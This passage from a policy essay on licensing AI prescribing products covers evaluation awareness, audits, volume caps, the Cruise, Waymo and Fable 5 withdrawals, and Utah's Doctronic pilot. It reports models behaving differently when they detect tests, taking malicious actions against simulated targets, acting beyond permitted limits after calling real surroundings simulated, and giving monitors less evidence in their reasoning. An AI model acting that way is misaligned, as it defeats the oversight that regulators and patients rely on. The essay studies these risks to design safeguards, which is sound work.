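| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, same reasoning setting | Mentioned in written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning | Mentioned in written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed staff tasks | Shown in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | Internal activity linked awareness to a choice | 32% |
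| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | Internal activity linked awareness to a choice | 43% |

The methods differ too much to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, but the figures rose at both companies. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

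Recognising a test does no harm if the model would act the same way anyway. Anthropic asks for this consistency, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance", in its constitution for Claude. But testers often cannot tell whether a model has it. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra seldom misbehaved in its scenarios. Apollo did not consider these low rates substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because evaluation awareness was high and testing lasted only three days.

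Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated network. The model took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

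GPT-6 Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. If the model attacked only when it correctly identified a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. But AISI also points to real security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A prescribing product could similarly cause harm if it mistook a real patient for a test case.

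None of these tests involved prescriptions. Many used unusual situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which a model may recognise more easily than an ordinary renewal waiting for a doctor's signature. The results are a reason to check whether a clinical product behaves consistently, but they are weak evidence that any particular product behaves inconsistently.

### Why more supervised cases would not settle it

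Giving an AI product more autonomy because of its supervised record assumes that it will work in much the same way when nobody checks it. If it doesn't, a longer record only gives a more precise measure of how it behaves under supervision.

Suppose 100 AI products are being considered for promotion to unsupervised work. Sixty make serious errors in 0.1 per cent of cases, and thirty make them in 1 per cent. The other ten make such errors in 0.1 per cent of cases when they detect a check and in 1 per cent when they don't. Assume they detect every check during the supervised period.

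A regulator who requires 250 cases without a serious error will promote about 47 good products, two careless ones and eight inconsistent ones. A tougher test of 1,000 cases, with three errors allowed, will promote about 59 good products and almost no careless ones, but also nearly all ten inconsistent ones. Under either test, the share of inconsistent products rises from 10 per cent of applicants to about 14 per cent of those promoted.

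The invented figures exaggerate how cleanly products divide into types, but the problem does not depend on those figures. A regulator can remove openly careless products by demanding more supervised cases, but to find inconsistent ones, it needs evidence of how they behave when they do not detect a check.

Human trainees can also put on an act for their supervisors, but a resident has to keep it up through years of night shifts, in front of nurses and colleagues who see her when she is tired. Software doesn't get tired, so fatigue won't expose an act. A product can also be inconsistent without any intention to deceive, because training might have taught it to be more thorough when a case resembles an exam question.

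### Audits that come after the decision

A learner driver can always see her supervisor, but a clinic can supervise an AI product without giving it any sign that a doctor must approve its results. To do this, the clinic can give the product the same instructions and data during the supervised period that it will have later.

After promotion, the clinic can have a doctor review a random sample of cases the product has already handled. Because the sample is chosen afterward, the product's decisions cannot depend on which cases are reviewed. Even a highly test-aware model would have to treat all its cases alike or risk exposure in any of them. These audits directly measure the product's error rate when it works alone, though small samples and delayed harm limit them as usual.

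The company that sells the product should not choose the sample. An outside auditor could draw cases from a clinic's logs without warning the clinic or the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for companies that build the most capable AI models, which would host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

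Before promotion, a regulator can also test whether a product makes the same decisions in an exam as in normal use. It could give the product 1,000 past cases twice, once labelled as an exam and once through the clinic's ordinary software. Some decisions will change by chance, so the regulator would first need to measure how many change when the cases are repeated under identical conditions. If 30 decisions change under identical conditions and 80 change when the label does, the label probably affected about 50. Doctors could then check whether the unlabelled decisions were worse.

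This comparison works only if the ordinary version is convincing as real use. A product that detected that both versions were tests might give identical answers and still behave differently with patients.

### Checks drawn from real work

OpenAI made its tests of GPT-6 Astra more realistic by building them from 54,218 tasks that its staff had already given to AI agents. It removed the last step of each conversation and had the new model produce that step instead. Another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools, so nothing the model did could damage a real system.

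An AI monitor then graded the results, flagging as severe actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The replays were realistic but not perfect. An AI judge asked to pick the real version of a task from a pair chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replays. The rate in the original work was 0.76 per cent, but a mixture of other models had done that work.

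OpenAI also compared the models after excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53 per cent difference across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might.

A licensing body could use the same method with old prescriptions. It could replay 50,000 renewals from the past year, including some that doctors later found unsafe, and see what a new product would have done. Renewals that a doctor decided from the records alone would be the easiest to replay. If the product asks the patient a question that nobody asked at the time, the testers have to invent an answer, which makes the case less realistic.

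### Looking inside the model

If researchers could reliably tell from a model's internal activity when it had recognised a test, they could discard the affected results. They might also learn how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's had. Mowshowitz reports a further decline in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that never mentions a test in its reasoning may still have recognised that it was being tested.

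In Anthropic's method, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity during a test, and an AI judge then scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do.

The 43 per cent figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 does not measure how much, if at all, test awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this in the system card. A regulator would need that estimate, because a model that became slightly more polite during tests would be much less worrying than one that checked for drug interactions only when it detected a test. Researchers could look for such effects by suppressing the internal activity linked to test awareness and seeing which decisions change, but they would have to check that the suppression had not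 disrupted anything else.

For now, these tools are better at raising doubts about a product than at clearing it. Strong signs of test awareness are a good reason to delay promotion, but finding none may only mean that the tools missed them. A clinic that reaches a hosted model over the internet also cannot see the model's internal activity, so a regulator would depend on the developer's cooperation or on evaluators inside the company.

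### Caps after promotion

A cap on volume or stakes limits the damage even if every earlier test was misleading. This holds whether the product recognised the tests, was used on a new kind of patient, or had a fault that nobody found.

Suppose a product makes serious errors in 1 per cent of the cases it handles alone, ten times its rate under supervision. A doctor audits 120 randomly chosen renewals a day, catches every serious error among them, and suspends the product when she has found three. This will take her about two and a half days on average, however many renewals the product handles, but the more it handles, the more errors it will make in that time.

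| Renewals a day | Share the doctor audits | Serious errors before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50% | 6 |
| 1,200 | 10% | 30 |
| 12,000 | 1% | 300 |

The cap helps because one doctor can audit a large share of a small number of cases. If the clinic instead audited a fixed 5 per cent of cases, she would find the third serious error after about 60 had occurred, whatever the volume. A low cap would then only make those errors accumulate more slowly.

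A slow pace is still valuable when harm takes time to appear. If errors could be detected only by a blood test two months later, the product would make about 144 serious errors in that time at 240 renewals a day, and about 7,200 at 12,000 a day.

Caps on stakes are closer to the night and passenger limits on new drivers. A newly promoted product might renew only drugs for which a mistake does little damage before someone notices, and only while a clinician is on site. The clinic's software can enforce a cap of 240 renewals a day, whereas a teenager can ignore a curfew if nobody stops her.

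Regulators should be wary of lifting all limits at once. A model might recognise low-stakes cases as a trial and handle riskier ones differently. Each increase in volume or stakes should therefore start a new first period with its own cap and audits. Auditing 120 renewals a day for thirty days would let a regulator review 3,600 unsupervised cases before the next increase.

If a product could safely handle 12,000 renewals a day, a cap of 240 would leave the other 11,760 patients waiting or send them to busy doctors. The case for a short capped period is strong when a product is new, but it weakens as clean audits accumulate.

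### Anthropic's fourteen days

Some AI developers restrict their own new models in a similar way. OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra models to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and then restricted that use for a first period before making the models more widely available to staff as coding agents. It also began monitoring all of the models' tool use. OpenAI introduced these measures as part of a wider tightening of controls after an incident in which its earlier models misbehaved.

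In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can control, and he proposes legal speed limits for the whole industry.

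The two-week wait resembles a limit on night driving. The new model may do other work, but not work in which a mistake could spread to later models. Like California's night limit, the wait ends after a set time. Anthropic imposed it on itself and can shorten it, so it lacks the outside authority of a licence.

Critics think the wait is much too short. Häggström writes that its inadequacy "very nearly makes me speechless". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

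Amodei proposes that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates depend on a forecast of technology that doesn't exist yet, but this explanation is persuasive.

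The two-week wait, considered as a probation, should be judged mainly by what people can learn during it. GPT-6 Astra received about one severe flag for every 1,600 replayed tasks. A company that gave a similar model 5,000 ordinary tasks a day would expect about 44 such flags in 14 days, enough to notice if the rate had doubled since the previous model. The company would probably learn little about faults that occur once in a million tasks, or about behaviour that appears only in the research that the wait forbids. When that research began, the model would again have no record, so the research would need its own limits.

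## Withdrawing and restoring permission

Audits protect patients only if someone can stop the product when the results are bad. Medical boards have been stopping doctors from practicing for more than a century, though usually slowly. American officials have now also withdrawn permission from AI systems, in one case three days after release.

### How a doctor loses a licence

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a doctor keeps prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together, and complains to the state medical board. The board's staff ask the doctor for an explanation and the patients' records. Another doctor in the same specialty usually reads the records and judges whether the care was substandard. Boards close most complaints without formal discipline, sometimes with a private letter of concern.

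If the doctor seems likely to hurt someone before the case ends, the board can suspend his licence before holding a hearing, but he is entitled to a prompt one afterwards. The law allows this only for urgent danger, such as a surgeon who operates drunk. In other cases the doctor keeps working while the board prepares formal charges, and many cases end in a negotiated settlement.

That settlement is often probation. The doctor keeps his licence but has to meet conditions, typically for several years. The board might forbid him to prescribe opioids, require him to take a course on drug interactions and have another doctor review a sample of his charts. An experienced doctor then works under oversight similar to a senior resident's.

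If a doctor breaks the conditions on his licence, the board can revoke it. He can usually petition to get it back after a waiting period, often several years. The board had to prove its case to revoke the licence, but the doctor has to prove that he is fit to return. An AI scheme should likewise make the company prove that its product is fit to return, because the company knows far more than the regulator about whether it has fixed the product.

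### How often boards act, and how fast

The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* lists 65,005 licence holders and a record 3,938 new cases. That is about six cases for every 100 licence holders, though one person may account for several. In more than half of the cases, the main allegation was substandard care. A fuller edition, *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026), adds that the number of investigations started each year has risen by more than 70 per cent since 2020. The board closed 3,842 cases in 2025, 96 fewer than it opened.

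Serious discipline is much rarer. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, American medical boards suspend, revoke or otherwise seriously restrict the licences of roughly one doctor in a thousand each year. The low rate could mean that nearly all doctors are competent or that boards miss many who aren't.

Cases also take a long time. In 2010 California set out to cut the average enforcement case against a health professional from about three years to between 12 and 18 months. Even 12 months would be far too slow for software, because an AI product that renews 12,000 prescriptions a day would handle more than four million in that time.

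Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred studied medical board sanctions from 1994 to 2002 and found high rates of repeat sanctions among disciplined doctors. They recommended closer monitoring and less reliance on rehabilitation. Some of the repeat sanctions may reflect greater scrutiny, since someone reviews the charts of a doctor on probation. Even so, a disciplined doctor's promise to improve is poor evidence that he has improved.

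### The hospital's faster route

A hospital can restrict a surgeon's work within hours because it controls who works in its operating rooms. If her patients start bleeding unexpectedly after one type of operation, the hospital can suspend her privileges for that operation and let her continue performing the others. It may also begin a "focused professional practice evaluation", in which a colleague might watch her next ten operations, or review the notes from her last thirty, and report to a committee of the medical staff.

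A surgeon who lost her privileges could once move to another state and start over. Congress responded by creating the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Medical boards report their sanctions to it, insurers report malpractice payments, and hospitals report any action over competence or conduct that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. Hospitals also report doctors who resign to escape an investigation. They must check the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards.

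The 30-day threshold lets hospitals avoid a report by keeping the suspension short. Patients also cannot look up a doctor by name. In Penn LDI's table of the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, digital boards would keep a public database of disciplined AI models and the plans for correcting them, and could require a patch or extra guardrails as a condition of continued use. Publication would matter more for AI than for doctors, because one hospital may be running the same product that another has just switched off.

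### Permits for driverless cars

California already licenses one kind of AI, the self-driving car, in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which opens the cars to the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April. A maker of ordinary-sized self-driving cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

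Fifty thousand miles is roughly what one American drives in four years, so the requirement can expose common faults but not rare ones. Even so, few companies reach the later stages. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have received one to test without. Three have received permission to deploy cars with no human driver. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which has separate requirements for free and paid rides.

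A deployment permit has a scope, much as a nurse's licence does. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to list the conditions its cars are designed for and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. To change the listed conditions, the company must update its safety case and usually drive another 25,000 test miles.

The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of injury or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". The April rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive, without revoking the permit.

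Other officials have narrower powers. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits during an emergency such as a fire, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. California can safely give this power to many people because each order covers a small area and ends with the emergency.

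### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. It hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

The California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as the two main reasons that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the DMV believed Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

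The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement and let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, in effect returning the company to supervised work. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

New software could have addressed the DMV's complaint about Cruise's cars, but not its complaint about the company's honesty. A regulator learns about most incidents from the company's own recordings, and it cannot oversee a company that withholds some of them. A regulator would depend on a prescribing product's logs in the same way. Regulators should therefore penalize concealment more heavily than the fault it hid, and require outside access to the records as a condition of restoring permission.

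### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo's robotaxis began having trouble with freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. The company stopped using freeways in May and then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's report to the federal government described more than a dozen cases of robotaxis entering closed work zones. The company returned to freeways later in the year.

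On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

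Waymo continued its city rides and its freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. It also suspended its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The DMV was right to act, even though Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and has a much better crash record than human drivers. A good average over millions of miles doesn't protect a road crew if the cars sometimes drive into closed lanes. The DMV removed that danger while letting Waymo keep operating elsewhere, where it is safer than human drivers. In 2023 the DMV had withdrawn permission for all of Cruise's driverless work at once, though Cruise's concealment gave it a better reason to do so.

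The weak point was the earlier restoration of permission, which relied on a fix that did not work well enough. According to a DMV spokesman cited in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for similar ones in May. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision.

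Such proof takes a lot of driving. If the cars had been wrongly entering one in every 1,000 closures, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show that the rate had fallen. It can collect these encounters with a specialist at the wheel and stage the more awkward layouts on a closed course.

The DMV could also have told the public sooner. Its order took effect on 11 November, but the news came out on the 17th. Other states and cities with the same software on their roads had an interest in knowing at once.

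### Two models withdrawn on a Friday evening

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model.

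As Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Americans could in theory have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past the model's safeguards.

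Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

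The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. If its tests are right, the withdrawal prevented little, because an attacker could have used another model. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that this made the restriction hard to sustain. But officials may have worried that one bypass would lead to others, and emergency suspensions are meant for acting before the facts are clear. A doctor suspended this way would then receive written charges and a hearing, whereas Anthropic got negotiations.

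### When the criteria are secret

The executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. After the withdrawal, the reviews became much less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result licensing in all but name.

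The administration reportedly finished its framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

A power to withdraw permission is worse when its standards are secret. A developer cannot design a product to meet a standard it has never seen, so it has to ask officials about each release. Rivals cannot tell whether officials treat everyone alike, and a judge has little to measure a decision against. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

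The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It distrusts the secrecy around it because the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract, and a government could use hidden criteria to punish a critic. It wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

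Officials have a reason to keep some details secret, because publishing a test of hacking skill could help hackers, as well as developers who want to game the test. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects that the government may classify the benchmarks it uses to choose which models to review. Medical examiners keep their questions secret but publish the subjects, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. A government could similarly publish the kinds of harm that justify withdrawing permission, how severe the harm must be, which official decides and the time limit.

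Anthropic has begun drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The draft is a sensible start, but it does not yet set a score at which a model must be withdrawn, and it would bind the same companies that are writing it.

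| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | California DMV | California DMV | US Commerce Department |
| Stated grounds | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation, under published rules | Imminent hazard, under published rules | National security, with no details in the letter |
| What stopped | All driverless driving in California | Driverless freeway driving in California; Waymo also stopped it elsewhere | Both models, for all users |
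| What continued | Testing with a safety driver | City rides and staffed freeway tests | Anthropic's other models |
| Way back | Steps set by the DMV | Proof that the cars handle the hazards they had mishandled | Talks with the government and a new filter |
| Outcome | Never restored | No date for a decision | Restored after 19 days |

The Waymo order is the best model for an AI licence. The DMV could keep it narrow partly because Waymo's software could already distinguish freeways from city streets and avoid one of them. Anthropic had no way to block only the foreigners covered by the Commerce Department's order, so Americans lost access too. A licence should therefore require the company to build controls for such restrictions in advance. A regulator should be able to stop a prescribing product for a single drug, patient group, clinic or software version, and should test each control before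 the product first works on its own.

### Switching off every copy

Permission for an AI can end everywhere at once, as it did for Fable 5, and a company can also bring back an earlier version. A medical board can't restore a doctor's judgment to what it was five years ago, but a clinic can return to last month's software if the company has kept it running. An earlier version can also take over only part of the work. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Similarly, if a prescribing product misreads kidney results, an earlier version could take over prescribing only for the drugs that depend on those results.

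Returning to an older version does not always restore the earlier level of safety. The clinic may have changed its records system since that version was in use, or a drug may carry a new warning. The older version may also have a security hole that the update fixed. The company should therefore keep testing its fallback version on recent cases, so that problems are found before the version is needed.

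### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the product runs on computers its developer controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. These developers then lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users may have changed their copies, and some may never hear about a fault.

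A regulator keeps more control by licensing the assembled product than by licensing the model. If a company builds a prescribing service on downloaded weights, the regulator can still revoke the service's licence, and pharmacies can refuse its prescriptions. Most clinics would comply with the revocation because they could lose their own licences. The regulator would struggle only with people who never needed its permission, such as someone who runs the model at home and follows its dosing advice.

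Withdrawing permission after a model's weights are published mostly fails for dangers that don't depend on a pharmacy or a clinic, such as help with hacking. Publication is then irreversible, so the developer needs stronger evidence beforehand than it would for a hosted model it could switch off.

Open weights have the advantage that a clinic running its own copy can keep a tested version for as long as it likes, and no supplier can remove it. Regulators could preserve this advantage and still be able to have a model switched off by requiring every such clinic to register the version it uses and give them a contact who can shut it down.

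### When people depend on the product

Anthropic said its withdrawn models had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that developers' flagship products can disappear with little warning. Most users could move to another model, but patients who rely on an AI service for their drugs may not be able to find an alternative quickly.

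Suppose switching off a faulty prescribing product leaves one patient in 20 without a drug for a while, and one in 50 of those patients comes to serious harm. The withdrawal then seriously harms one patient in 1,000. This prevents four-fifths of the serious harm if the product would have harmed one patient in 200, but doubles it if the product would have harmed only one in 2,000.

A good fallback changes this calculation more than a better estimate of the fault does. If pharmacists could extend existing prescriptions for 30 days, and only one patient in 200 missed any doses, the withdrawal would harm one patient in 10,000. Even the smaller fault would then justify withdrawing the product. The extension would be unsafe for some patients, including those whose last prescription was the product's mistake, so doctors would have to see them first.

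Dependence also grows with time. A clinic that has used a product for three years may have let go of the doctors who once handled renewals, and those who remain may be out of practice at handling them. The NHS had a similar problem with physician associates. A regulator who expects a withdrawal to cause chaos will put it off, and a company may come to count on the delay.

Clinics can keep withdrawal possible by practising without the product. One day every three months, a clinic could switch it off without warning staff and see how many renewals they complete. If they complete only a third, the other two-thirds have no cover. The clinic could then hire someone, arrange help from a neighbouring clinic or reduce the number of patients who use the product. These drills cost money, and in a region short of doctors there may be no cover to arrange. In that case, the regulator should allow a slower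 withdrawal for minor faults, with doctors taking over the riskiest patients first.

### Setting a trigger in advance

People find it easier to agree on a threshold before they know whose product will cross it. But a threshold can stop a good product that crosses it by chance. Suppose doctors audit 1,000 randomly chosen renewals a month from all the clinics that use a product, and catch every serious error among them. A good product makes such errors in 0.1 per cent of cases, or about one a month in the audit. A product that has gone wrong makes them in 0.5 per cent.

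| Errors in a month that trip the trigger | Chance that a good product trips it within a year | Chance that a bad product trips it in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 21% | 73% |
| 5 | 4% | 56% |

No single threshold both spares good products and catches bad ones quickly. A threshold of three errors would stop most good products at some point in the year, and a threshold of five would let nearly half of bad ones survive their first month. The regulator can use both. After three errors, doctors would go back to approving every renewal, which takes time but keeps the service available to patients, and after five, the product would be stopped.

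More people should have the power to stop a product where a mistaken stop does less harm, as with California's emergency zones. Any pharmacist or clinician should be able to halt one kind of renewal at one clinic. The company should be able to halt its whole product at any time, but should have to tell the regulator when it does. Only the regulator should be able to suspend a product nationally against the company's wishes. In Utah, the medical board could only ask officials to halt the prescribing pilot.

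The decision to restart a product should be more independent of the company than the decision to stop it, because the company loses money every day the product is off. Someone outside the company should therefore judge whether the fix works. The regulator should also have a deadline for examining the evidence, because an official who fears blame could otherwise leave a repaired product off indefinitely.

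The plan below is for a product that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. Its numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would set its own based on how much harm each kind of error causes.

| Trigger | Who may pull it | Fallback | Proof needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful renewal that looks like the product's fault | Any clinician or pharmacist involved | A doctor handles that drug at that clinic | An explanation of the cause, and correct decisions on past cases with the same features |
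| Three serious errors in a month's 1,000 audited renewals | The clinics' software, automatically | A doctor approves each renewal before it takes effect | 1,000 new supervised cases with no more than two serious errors |
| Five serious errors in the same audit | The regulator, within a day | The last version that passed recent tests, under supervision; otherwise 30-day extensions by pharmacists | A tested fix, the same 1,000 supervised cases, and then a capped return at a few clinics |
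| The company hid or misreported an incident | The regulator | Doctors or another licensed product, with patients moved in order of risk | An outside audit of the company's logs, and continued outside access to them |
| Signs of grave danger, before the facts are clear | The head of the regulator, for 14 days at most, with written reasons | The same as for five serious errors | None from the company: the suspension ends unless the regulator proves its case at a hearing |

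## A worked case: Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is the closest American medicine has come to a stepped licence for AI. It lists the drugs covered, sets out three phases of supervision and lets the state end the agreement. Utah has also published much of the paperwork, including its medical board's request to suspend the pilot, so outsiders can check how officials handled each decision.

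### A state office that can suspend rules

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that suspends specific rules for a limited time so that companies can test a product under supervision. Companies in any industry can apply. According to the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, it can exempt a company from a rule, cap its fines, or give it time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty.

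An applicant for a medical pilot now submits a short proposal and then a long one, typically 20 to 50 pages. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess the long proposal, and the Office tests the product for weaknesses before signing an agreement.

Doctronic's ten-page proposal relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, which tested the AI on new complaints, whereas the pilot uses it to renew existing prescriptions.

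### What Doctronic may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still open to patients in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

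The agreement suspends enforcement of three main sets of rules, but patients keep their right to sue. The state's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal as planned. It will not discipline the doctor whose name appears on the prescription, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. The AI is also exempt from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

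The agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Suppose a patient has run out of blood-pressure tablets. She proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

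Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. She pays $4 and can ask for a human doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

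The AI may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, from vitamin C and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list includes benzonatate, a cough medicine, although state officials describe the pilot as treating chronic conditions.

The list limits the drugs but not the patients. It sets no maximum age and does not exclude people with kidney disease. The AI is supposed to escalate such cases when their complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not specify.

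### Two hundred and fifty patients, counted once

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients in total, across the whole drug list. The *JAMA Health Forum* commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as the first 250 patients. Some later accounts describe a much longer first phase. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic gives 250 requests in each group of medicines.

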